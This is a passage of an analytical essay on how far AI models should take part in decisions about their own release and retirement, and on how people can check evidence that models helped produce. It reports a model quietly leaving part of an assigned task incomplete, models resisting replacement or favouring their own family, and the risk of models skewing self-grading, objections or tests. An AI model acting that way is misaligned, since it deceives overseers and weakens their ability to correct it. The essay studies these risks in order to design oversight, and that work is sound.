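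Whether giving each person a veto is worth the delays depends on how much worse it is to release an unsafe model than to hold up a safe one. If 15 in every 100 models are unsafe, the veto does better than a majority vote of three people when releasing an unsafe model is more than 17 times as bad. A company could easily accept that ratio for a model that might help someone cause a disaster, but it probably wouldn't for a minor update to a translation tool.

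The two people's errors are unlikely to be completely independent. If they always made the same mistakes, a second veto would add nothing, and the company would block 75% of unsafe models instead of 94%. Two executives who read the same summary from the earlier version could block close to 75%, or far fewer if the summary omits the failure.

### Which order suits which decision

For ordinary decisions that people make reasonably well, it is usually best for one person to record a judgement first, the AI to judge separately, and someone else to settle disagreements. Berger and colleagues suggest having the most skilled staff settle them, since these staff are expensive and only a minority of cases reach them. Concealing which answer came from the AI would probably help. If people are barely better than chance, as with the hotel reviews, the organisation should give the AI's answer more weight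 or let the AI decide.

When a decision concerns the AI system itself, the same order leaves too many of the risks in place. At least two people should record their votes and reasons before they see any recommendation from the system, and the system should have no vote that counts towards release. Where a mistake could do serious damage, any one of these people should be able to block the release. The theory of biased advice supports hearing from the system afterwards, particularly if it can point to evidence that people can check. Anyone who then changes their vote from blocking to release should have to name the test record that changed their mind, so that the company can tell whether they were responding to new information or to persuasion.

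The company should treat the system's objections differently from its support. If a model that normally favours its own family recommends against a release, the company has good reason to investigate before going ahead. But the objection shouldn't settle the decision, because some models in the replacement experiments deferred too readily.

After a veto, the person who blocked the release can ask for a missing test, and the company can vote again when it has the result. This would allow the release of many of the safe models that fail the first vote. But if the company repeats the vote with new pairs of people until one pair approves the release, an unsafe model with a 6% chance of passing each time has a 28% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. A second vote should therefore require new evidence and include the people who objected the first time.

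## What part do models play in decisions about their own release and retirement?

People make the final decision to release a model at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, at least, models do much of the work leading up to that decision. In August 2026, Anthropic had a Claude model review the company's account of the dangers of Claude models. Anthropic also interviews models before it retires them, but only after it has made that decision.

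### How Anthropic decides on a release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, requires a risk report every three to six months. Staff experts assess how dangerous the company's models are and whether their benefits justify the danger, then draft the report. Other staff look for weaknesses in it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, then receive the report and comments. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for any plans to release a model.

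Afterwards they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of the board's members. The board and the trust have to approve a report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on a marginal risk argument, namely that Anthropic's models add little to the dangers other companies' models already create.

Anthropic does not have to wait for its next report to release a model. If a new model is significantly more capable than any whose risks the company has already analysed publicly, the company publishes a separate analysis of it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi objected that version 3.0 contained no gate that a model had to pass before release. He wanted any substantial increase in capability to require approval from the board and the trust, as well as from the two people who decide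 now. The Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving relevant deployment decisions, so one person's judgement does serve as a gate of a kind.

| Step | Who acts under the policy | A model's part |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Staff, and outside testers where appropriate | Claude Opus 4.6 helped to debug and analyse its own tests |
| Drafting the risk report | Staff experts | The policy doesn't mention one |
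| Criticising the draft | Other staff, and usually trusted outsiders | Claude Mythos 5 reviewed the August 2026 draft |
| Deciding | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The policy doesn't mention one |
| Informing or approving | Board and trust | The policy doesn't mention one |
| Making the model available | The policy doesn't specify | The policy doesn't mention one |

The policy reserves the decision for two people but doesn't bar models from helping with the preparation. An expert could comply by editing a first draft written by Claude, which the National Institutes of Health would not allow a grant reviewer to do. The chief executive could ask Claude to summarize the 186-page August report.

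Where Anthropic's policy calls for outside review, the reviewers and their managers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone there. There is no comparable rule for a model that reviews a report on itself.

### Models that work on their own tests

The clearest example is in Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the company's published account of its tests on the model. Staff used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could use such work to influence how people measured its abilities. The company did not think Opus 4.6 posed this risk, but it recognised that teams in a hurry might accept code changes they did not fully understand.

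In the release example, an earlier version of the model wrote the tests. Here the new model worked on its own release, which is possible because a company can use a model internally before releasing it. By the time executives consider a release, the model may already have been helping their staff for weeks.

*Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) describes how Anthropic now also reviews models before internal use. The review is short, consists mainly of discussions among the people most involved, and relies largely on tests of earlier training snapshots. Anthropic began with limited use of Model 2, an unreleased model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, in places with better controls. It has no plan to release Model 2, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). An unreleased model can still help build and test its successors, so for a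 company worried about a model's influence, the decision to use it internally may matter more than the decision to release it.

Claude models produce other evidence about Claude. Zvi reports that a Mythos model checks Anthropic's training tasks for any that might reward seeking power, and that older Claude models monitor the company's internal use of AI and review changes to its code.

People may read little of such evidence, as a 2026 investigation shows. For eleven months, filters meant to stop Claude models from helping anyone make biological weapons had not run on conversations with outside contractors. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written, and it flagged 1,197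 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

People could not have done the first pass, because at ten seconds an exchange it would have taken one person about 185 working years. Staff could have read a sample of the conversations that Sonnet 5 had not flagged, but The Next Web doesn't mention such a check. Even if they had read 3,000 of those exchanges and found no problem, that would only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than one in a thousand was harmful, so more than 100,000 harmful exchanges could still have been missed. A rule that excluded every Claude model from this investigation would probably have meant using another developer's model or leaving most of the material unread.

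A model can also leave work incomplete by declining part of a job. As part of a controlled safety experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to help find new kinds of training data that would make a model misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones. Anthropic found out three days later, when someone read the notebook recording the work. Zvi thinks Claude had some reason to hesitate, since the request could also serve a harmful purpose, but should have refused openly. Claude's reason hardly matters to someone who relies on the results without knowing that the search was incomplete.

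Anthropic's policy anticipates that models may do much of the research behind risk assessments, and recommends that developers then consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the key evidence. This advice is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it unilaterally. It applies only once AI can replace a company's researchers or has dramatically accelerated progress, and Anthropic says its models have not reached that point. The advice would be more useful if it applied as soon as a model worked on its own tests, which has already happened.

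### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026 but shelved it. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework describes a process much like Anthropic's. Staff test a model and report on its capabilities and safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the reports and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The framework gives none of these roles to a model. However, Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI intended to rewrite its safety rules, so the company may have followed a different procedure in September.

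The public facts about GPT-6.1 Astra cover the test result and the outcome, but not who made the decision or whether a model helped run or interpret the tests. The case shows that a company can hold back a valuable product when its own tests go badly. It is weaker evidence about subtle bias, which matters most in close cases. A narrow pass would be better evidence, but a company has less reason to explain a decision to release.

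A company that shelves a model's release may still use the model internally. If OpenAI kept using GPT-6.1 Astra for research, the model could help test the next one.

### Claude's review of the August 2026 risk report

In its report of August 14, 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Axios reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Mythos 5, one of the models the report assesses, reviewed the draft, and the report includes its review.

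According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave Mythos 5 access to internal Slack channels, documents and code to review a draft of the company's assessment of Claude models. Anthropic asked whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything the company knew, or redacted too much. Mythos 5 took 24 minutes and began its review by disclosing a conflict of interest: "I am a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models." It then described the draft as candid and largely faithful to what the company knew.

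The review also made three criticisms. It called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and that some evaluations had leaked into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted an incident that Mythos 5 rated among the most informative about the models' alignment, when the company could have published an abstracted version.

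Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them. It said that, with more time, all but the objection about redaction would have been worth addressing in more detail, but it published the report without doing so. So the review gave readers more information but seems to have changed little in the assessment itself.

The criticisms are more valuable than the praise, for the reason Milgrom and Roberts gave about evidence from interested parties. Staff can check whether a data filter failed, but to check "largely faithful" they would have to read the same material themselves. A model that had overlooked something, or had a reason to leave it out, could have reached the same verdict. The criticisms also made Anthropic's models look less safe, so a simple bias towards the company or its models doesn't explain them. But a few criticisms don't show that the review found the worst problems, and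 a mild objection can make the rest of a review more convincing.

According to The Next Web, Mythos 5 also wrote that senior staff had disagreed over whether to raise the rating, which few outsiders could have known. This helps readers, who would otherwise see only the final rating. It also means the model had access to an internal argument about how dangerous it was. A company that might one day want to keep a decision from a model would have to hold that argument somewhere the model couldn't access.

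People had done similar work before. Anthropic's internal Stress-Testing Team and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the company's pilot risk report at its request and commented on the redactions (Anthropic, 2025). METR also reviewed the automated research section of the February 2026 report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on a draft of an internal review, Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version. In May, METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report with changes similar to those the updated review already covered.

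METR's review therefore probably had more effect on the text, while Mythos 5 could search the company's records directly. This difference in access helps explain why a company might want both. It also means Anthropic cannot tell how much of what Mythos 5 found came from the model's ability and how much from its access. Anthropic could find out by giving a person, or another developer's model, the same access and question, and comparing the results.

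The Next Web and Zvi both report that the trust did not request an outside review of the August report, although Anthropic (2026) had given it the power to do so in April. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a report covers models that have reached the threshold for automated research and omits information that outsiders would need to assess it. In September, Amodei (2026), who heads Anthropic, committed the company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access.

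Even a compulsory review could come too late to affect a decision. Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of giving it to the board and the trust, and asks for comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. The company says it will try to have the outside reviewers finish before the board and the trust conduct their review. That would help the board, but the reviewers would need to finish even earlier to inform the two people who decide.

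### Interviews before retirement

In its November 2025 *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to interview each model about its development and use before retiring it, and to record any preferences the model has about future models. The company does not promise to act on those preferences. It will also keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every publicly released model, and of models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists.

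Keeping the weights may matter more than the interview, because a company that has stored a model can run it again if people come to think that retiring it was a mistake. Anthropic gave several reasons for the commitments, including users' attachment to particular models, the possibility that models have welfare, and safety. In tests, some Claude models had behaved badly when they faced replacement and had no acceptable way to object.

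Anthropic tried out the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The model's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement and included requests to standardise the interviews and give more support to users who had come to value a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a page of guidance for users who had to switch models.

Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired in January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. In its interviews, it expressed interest in continuing to explore subjects it cared about and in sharing its thoughts. Anthropic suggested a blog, Opus 3 agreed, and the company began publishing weekly essays by the model. Staff review the essays before they appear but do not edit them. Anthropic also kept Opus 3 available to paying users of its Claude app and to developers who asked for access. The company described these steps as specific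 to Opus 3 and did not commit to doing the same for other models.

In both cases Anthropic acted on preferences that were easy to meet. Neither interview could have prevented the retirement, because the company had already decided on it. These cases show that a company can ask a model about its preferences and respond to them, but they don't test what happens when a preference is much harder to meet, such as another year of full service or a veto over the training of the model's successor.

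Anthropic has also made a broader promise to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect it, which could easily include a release or a new restriction. The promise appears in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which describes the character it wants its models to have. When the company interviewed copies of Opus 4.6 before release, their requests included a voice in decisions.

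### Should people hear from the system?

Hearing from a system is useful partly because it may have found faults that people missed. In 24 minutes, Mythos 5 could search far more internal material than an employee could, and it identified weaknesses that Anthropic accepted. Anthropic's policy gives staff a way to report breaches, anonymously if they prefer, but mentions no equivalent for models. A model that finds a misleading test result while fixing code might have nobody to tell except the person who assigned the work.

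A model's knowledge of its own inner workings is less reliable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey activated a concept inside a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best-performing model, Claude Opus 4.1, identified the concept about 20% of the time. That rate justifies further study, but it is too low for executives to rely on a model's statement that it has no hidden aims.

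The other reason is that the system may have interests of its own. Long, Sebo and colleagues argued in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious or capable enough as agents to matter morally. They want companies to start assessing their models for this and preparing policies. If a model has interests that retirement or restriction would affect, it would have a claim to a hearing even if the hearing didn't make the decision more accurate, much like the builder whose house the Wandsworth board pulled down.

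However, a hearing also gives the system a way to influence the decision. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems changed people's opinions more than champion debaters did, partly by writing so much so quickly. A model could also be wrong about its own motives without lying. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic attributes recent incidents partly to its models' motivated reasoning. A model that reasons its way to a convenient conclusion may describe that reasoning sincerely and at length.

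Training also shapes what the system says. If a developer rewards a model for being calm about retirement, and the model later says in its interview that it is at peace with retirement, the statement may be true, but the developer would have heard the same thing either way. In experiments by Migliarini and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed to be replaced by nearly every challenger. It may have had no objection, or training may have made it unlikely to voice one.

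Recording models' preferences gives a company a further reason to shape those preferences. Rejecting a recorded preference could embarrass the company, and the easiest way to avoid that is to train models whose preferences match its plans. The company could also use a model's approval in publicity, presenting it as a safeguard much as the companies that Wilson and colleagues accuse of "humanwashing" present a human in the loop.

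These objections affect the two reasons for a hearing differently. If the purpose is to find faults, it matters less that training shaped the model, because staff can check a claim about a test record regardless of its source. But executives might respond to the model's argument instead of checking the claim. If the purpose is to protect the model's interests, its influence on executives is easier to limit, because a request to preserve the weights needn't affect the release vote. But the effect of training is a much more serious problem here, because nobody can check such a request against a record.

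A company could reduce that problem by interviewing the same model at several stages of training, varying the wording of the questions, and publicly disclosing how it trained the model to talk about retirement. If a preference appeared only after training that rewarded it, the company would have little reason to treat it as the model's own. A preference that persisted across training stages and wordings would still be uncertain evidence of an interest, but it might justify a cheap precaution such as storing the weights.

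It therefore makes sense to handle a model's statements about faults separately from its preferences about retirement. The statements should come before a release decision, while there is time to act on them. The preferences can go to different people, who decide what to do about them but have no vote on the release.

### A written statement in the release example

The company in the release example could let the earlier version make a statement about faults if people settle the evidence first, record their own judgements before reading the statement, and answer it in writing.

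To keep the evidence from changing, staff copy the test code, the full records and the summary to storage that the earlier version can read but not change. They then ask it what is missing or misdescribed in the evidence. It can write up to one page, and each claim has to cite a record or name a test that staff could run. Meanwhile, the executives read the evidence and separately record their votes and reasons before they read the page. Someone replies to each claim, accepting or rejecting it with a reason, and the executives vote again.

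Fixing the evidence keeps the earlier version from changing records to match its statement. But if that version identifies a missing test, staff should run that test, and a rule against adding the result would defeat the purpose of asking. People can add to the evidence as long as they keep the original copy intact.

Recording votes first lets the company see how far the statement sways people, and an example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose that, as in the earlier arrangement, either of two people can block a release. Each is right 75% of the time, and 15 in every 100 candidate models are unsafe. About 0.9 unsafe models per 100 candidates would get past both people. If the statement reveals a real fault in a third of those, and staff confirm it, the figure falls to about 0.6. About 48 safe models would also get past both people, and if the statement raises a false alarm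 about a tenth of them, the company runs roughly five extra rounds of testing per 100 candidates. The extra testing would be reasonable when an unsafe release could do serious harm.

Now suppose the statement also includes a case for release, and each person drops a third of their correct objections after reading it. Each person then blocks only half of the unsafe models. Before counting any faults the statement reveals, unsafe releases rise from 0.9 to about 3.8 per 100 candidates. Even if the statement still reveals a third of the faults that people miss, it does more harm than good once it leads each person to drop more than about 7.5% of their correct objections. The company should therefore ask only about faults, and keep the rule that anyone who withdraws an objection has to cite a test record.

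A drawback of this restriction is that an overcautious person may misread a result and block a safe model, and the earlier version might be the first to detect the mistake. That version should be able to point out the misreading, since staff can check the claim, but not to argue that the benefits of release outweigh the remaining risk, which is for the executives to judge.

The earlier version might also learn to use objections strategically. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much less willing to accept replacement by Claude than by its own successor, so a model might find far more faults in a rival company's model than in its own successor. The company can limit the damage by having an objection trigger a specific test with a deadline instead of an open-ended delay. It could also give the same evidence to an unrelated model and check whether it raises the same objections.

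In its August review, Anthropic met one of the three conditions by publishing an answer. Mythos 5 worked on a draft while people were still preparing the report, and it is unclear from the published accounts whether the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had recorded their views before reading its comments. Time was also short, and a 24-minute review is of limited use if staff have no time to act on its findings. A company should set aside perhaps a week between the statement and the final vote, and postpone the vote if it needs longer to check a serious claim.

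Once the company knows how a release turned out, it can check the model's written answer against the outcome. After several releases, it can count how many of the model's claims were correct and how many the company wrongly rejected, and identify later problems that were missing from the answers. The company will have only a few cases, and each new version may behave differently, but this is better than judging the model by how reasonable its statements sound.

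Even a perfectly run hearing can reveal a gap in the tests only if the earlier version of the model identifies it. A model that could detect a missing test might well have written that test already.

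## How can people check evidence that the model helped to produce?

Executives who vote on a release without consulting their model still depend on it if it wrote the safety tests, ran them or graded the answers. Suppose the new model gave dangerous instructions in forty tests, and an earlier version graded thirty of those answers as safe. The summary would list ten failures instead of forty. Checking the summary against the grades would not reveal the error, because thirty of the grades are wrong.

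People could check the evidence by redoing all the work, but few companies have enough staff for that. They need to redo a small part in a way that would show whether the rest was wrong. Election officials have a similar problem with voting machines, and computer scientists have proposed a standard to address it.

### A standard from voting machines

In *On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems*, Rivest and Wack (2006) call a voting system software-independent if an unnoticed fault in its software cannot cause an undetectable change in the election result. They recommend avoiding systems that fail this test.

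A touchscreen voting machine that keeps votes only in its memory is not software-independent. If the software moves one vote in fifty to the wrong candidate, a recount returns the same wrong totals. An optical scanner may have the same fault, but officials can hand-count the paper ballots that voters marked. *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems* (Rivest, 2008) gives optical scanning as an example of a software-independent system.

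The standard allows even unreliable software, and people don't need to find the fault in the code. But it requires only that people could detect an error, so paper ballots that nobody counts would satisfy it, even if a software error put the wrong candidate in office.

In the release example, a raw record of each test is the equivalent of the paper ballot. It contains the exact prompt, the new model's full answer and anything the new model did through software tools. A simple logging program should save this record before the earlier version handles it, in storage that neither model can change. The earlier version's grades should go in a separate file.

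Staff also need to repeat the count without the model. This requires a numbered list of the tests, rules for passing that a person can apply, and a program that adds up the grades and is short enough to read. Staff can then check that every test on the list has exactly one record. If the earlier version ran a test three times and reported the best result, the log would contain three records for it. Raw records also make mistakes easier to fix, because staff can regrade old answers instead of running the tests again.

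Test records are harder to check than ballots. A voter can see whether a ballot is right, but someone reading a test record may need an expert to judge whether an answer about chemistry would help a poisoner. The list of safety tests is also never complete, unlike an election's fixed list of candidates.

### How many records do people have to read?

Call a record faulty if a careful person would grade it differently from the model. If a share *p* of all records is faulty and people read *n* of them at random, the chance of finding at least one fault is:

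1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record, reviewers need to read at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) randomly chosen records, where *p* is the fraction that are faulty. If 1% are faulty, they need to read 299. If they overlook half of the faults they read, they need to read about twice as many records.

| Share of records that are faulty | Records to read if reviewers catch every fault | Records to read if they miss half |
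|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Checking 299 records at five minutes each would take one person about 25 hours, and checking 2,995 would take about 250. A company can spare 25 hours for any important release. The sample size needed hardly depends on how many records exist, so 299 is enough for thirty thousand records or thirty million.

Staff can read slightly fewer records when the collection is small. If five of 5,000 records are faulty, staff have to read about 2,250. They can read far fewer if they know where a fault would matter. If all five faulty records are among 500 tests on dangerous subjects, staff can sample those tests alone and read about 225.

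The arithmetic assumes that people choose the records at random, after the logging program has saved them and by a method the model can't predict. It doesn't apply to "representative examples" that the earlier version picked. Reviewers should also grade each answer before they see the model's grade.

A company can measure how many faults its reviewers miss by planting records with known faults among the records they check. If it plants forty and reviewers find only twenty, the right-hand column of the table applies.

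If reviewers check 299 records chosen at random and find no faults, the company can be 95% confident that less than 1% of all records are faulty. Out of 100,000, that could still be nearly a thousand. Random checks are good at catching errors that recur, such as those made by a grader that is too lenient, but very poor at catching a single decisive failure, because a sample of 299 has only a 0.3% chance of including any particular record. If reviewers do find a fault, there are probably many more like it, so the company should regrade every test of the same kind.

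### What a sample cannot find

A test that nobody ran leaves no record, so people could read the entire log without noticing that it was missing. To look for gaps, they need to write their own list of dangers before they read the test code, then compare the two. The earlier version of the model can suggest additions afterwards, but if it writes the first list, people are likely to overlook the same dangers it does.

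Sampling also fails when the grading rules are wrong. Suppose a rule counts any answer that includes a safety warning as safe. Reviewers who apply that rule will agree with the model that a dangerous answer is safe if it includes a warning. A few reviewers should therefore ignore the rules and judge whether each answer would help someone do harm.

Test code may not test the behavior it is named for. Staff can check this without reading the code by running the test on a model they have deliberately trained to misbehave in the relevant way. If that model passes, the test doesn't work.

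Even accurate records of a good test can be weak evidence. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until it passes, the pass doesn't show that the adjustments fixed the underlying problem. It is safer to keep some tests back and run them once, on the finished model. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test, and reading the records more carefully may not reveal this.

### Can another developer's model do the checking?

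A model from another company could read every record, even when there are too many for people to read, and it has no obvious tie to the system concerned. Its usefulness depends on whether it makes different mistakes from that system.

Anthropic and OpenAI provided a precedent for checks between rivals in August 2025, when they reported that each had run its own safety tests on the other's public models, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially around misuse. OpenAI found that Claude 4 models generally followed the order of priority among their instructions, but did less well at resisting attempts to talk them out of their safeguards.

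This helps with missing tests because each company brought its own list. But both companies tested models that were already public, so the results came too late for the original release decisions. The exercise also didn't measure whether the two companies' models make the same mistakes when grading.

The evidence on whether different models make the same mistakes is indirect and not very encouraging. Roytburg and colleagues traced most apparent self-preference to questions that judges find difficult, and an outside model may struggle with the same questions. Switching to an outside grader could therefore remove the favouritism but leave most of the errors.

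Suppose two models each miss 20% of faults. If their misses are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If the second model also misses half of what the first missed, 10% do, and if they miss exactly the same faults, 20% do. A company can find out roughly which case it is in by planting 100 faults and checking how many of the first model's misses the second catches. The first model would miss about 20. If the second caught 16 of those, that would suggest their misses are independent, while catching only three or four would mean the second model adds little.

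The outside model is probably most useful for choosing which records people should read. Staff could read every record on which the two models disagree, plus a random sample of those that both passed. The sample is essential because any mistake the models share will be in that group. If the models disagree on 4% of 5,000 records, staff would read those 200 and a sample of 299 others, which is about a week's work for one person.

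Secrecy is one practical obstacle, because using a rival's model usually means sending records about an unreleased product to computers outside the company. The company could run a model with public weights on its own computers, but the most capable models usually don't have public weights.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can bring their own list of dangers and read the original records if the company lets them in. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that embedded evaluators verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised evaluators the same kind of access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

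On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to receive the reports. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable and that executives including Microsoft's Satya Nadella attended the meeting without signing. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing.

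Under the accord, an outsider assesses whether the company's controls "are operating as intended" (wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). This is a narrower question than whether the company chose the right controls. If the test code never checked for some danger, an auditor could still truthfully report that all the tests ran as intended.

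In October, Anthropic described the access it had given six METR researchers. They received company computers, office space and access to internal tools comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Staff can talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment, but the researchers cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture. Anthropic also listed four conditions for outside evaluators: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. Expertise includes being able to tell when an evaluation has failed, for instance because a model is faking good behaviour.

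Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Under the final terms, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

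OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

| Evaluator | Task | Scale | Publication |
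|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people with employee-like access | No veto; narrow redactions |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | A limited review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information |
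| Transluce, at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks | Nothing about models used only internally |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Embedded researchers with their own software | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

METR also has an agreement with OpenAI to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce's project is the most relevant to missing tests because it examines what OpenAI's tests cover. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow it with a longer assessment in early 2027, which would include how test results inform release decisions.

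Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a reprinted CNBC report. OpenAI disputed a former employee's account that staff were now afraid to engage with outsiders. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

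METR relies on donations and accepts no fee, while Anthropic pays Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, directly for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty is a poor choice by that standard, even if its staff are good.

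### What METR has found so far

The most detailed outside findings come from a separate METR project, which began before the embedded programme. From August 12 to October 29, METR studied internal Anthropic data and interviewed staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is very uncertain.

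Access to unreleased models changed the result. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's figure on a similar index rose to 1.9 when it included those models. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that, in informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model estimated their productivity at about 12 times its normal level on average. METR treated this as very weak evidence. In May, it had similarly judged that a staff survey in the February risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the way it framed the questions.

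METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Claude Mythos 5's favourable review of the draft, because METR's conclusion is about the public version.

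The public can't check METR's conclusions in detail either, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, withheld almost nothing important to its conclusions.

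A few outsiders have checked the evidence, and everyone else has to trust their conclusions. This is better than trusting the company's own conclusions, especially as the outsiders found something unwelcome, but it is not as good as a check that anyone can repeat.

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy. If she is right, the policy's advice to consider whether AI systems have manipulated key evidence now applies. McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

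Some security specialists, including Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, doubt that six people are enough. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Krell objected that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, and that six people would spend most of their capacity keeping up with the documents. He is probably right about a general audit. But for a random check of one set of records, six people reading full time could check about 2,900 records a week at five minutes each, nearly enough to detect a fault rate of 0.1%. A small team therefore does best with a few well-defined questions that it has chosen itself.

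### Do evaluators rely on the model they assess?

Evaluators who use Claude to search Claude's records have the same problem as the executives. There is little public evidence on how often this happens. KSL reports that AI companies give METR tokens, meaning credit for using their models, and that METR uses these for evaluations, research and engineering. Testing a model requires tokens, but their use for research and engineering suggests that METR also uses the companies' models as tools. KSL doesn't specify which models do which work or how people check it.

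Some reliance on the model is hard to avoid when a company's agents produce more text than six people could read. Even an evaluator who brings no AI tools may use the company's internal search. If that search runs on the company's model, the model influences which documents the evaluator sees.

A ban on AI tools would limit evaluators to reading a tiny part of the evidence. They could instead use these tools under the rules suggested for the company, by keeping the raw records, using another developer's model where possible, and reading a random sample by hand. They should also disclose which models they used and for what. METR has promised that its report on Anthropic will describe the limits of its work, and that description would be a natural place for this disclosure.

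### A waiting period before a model helps build the next

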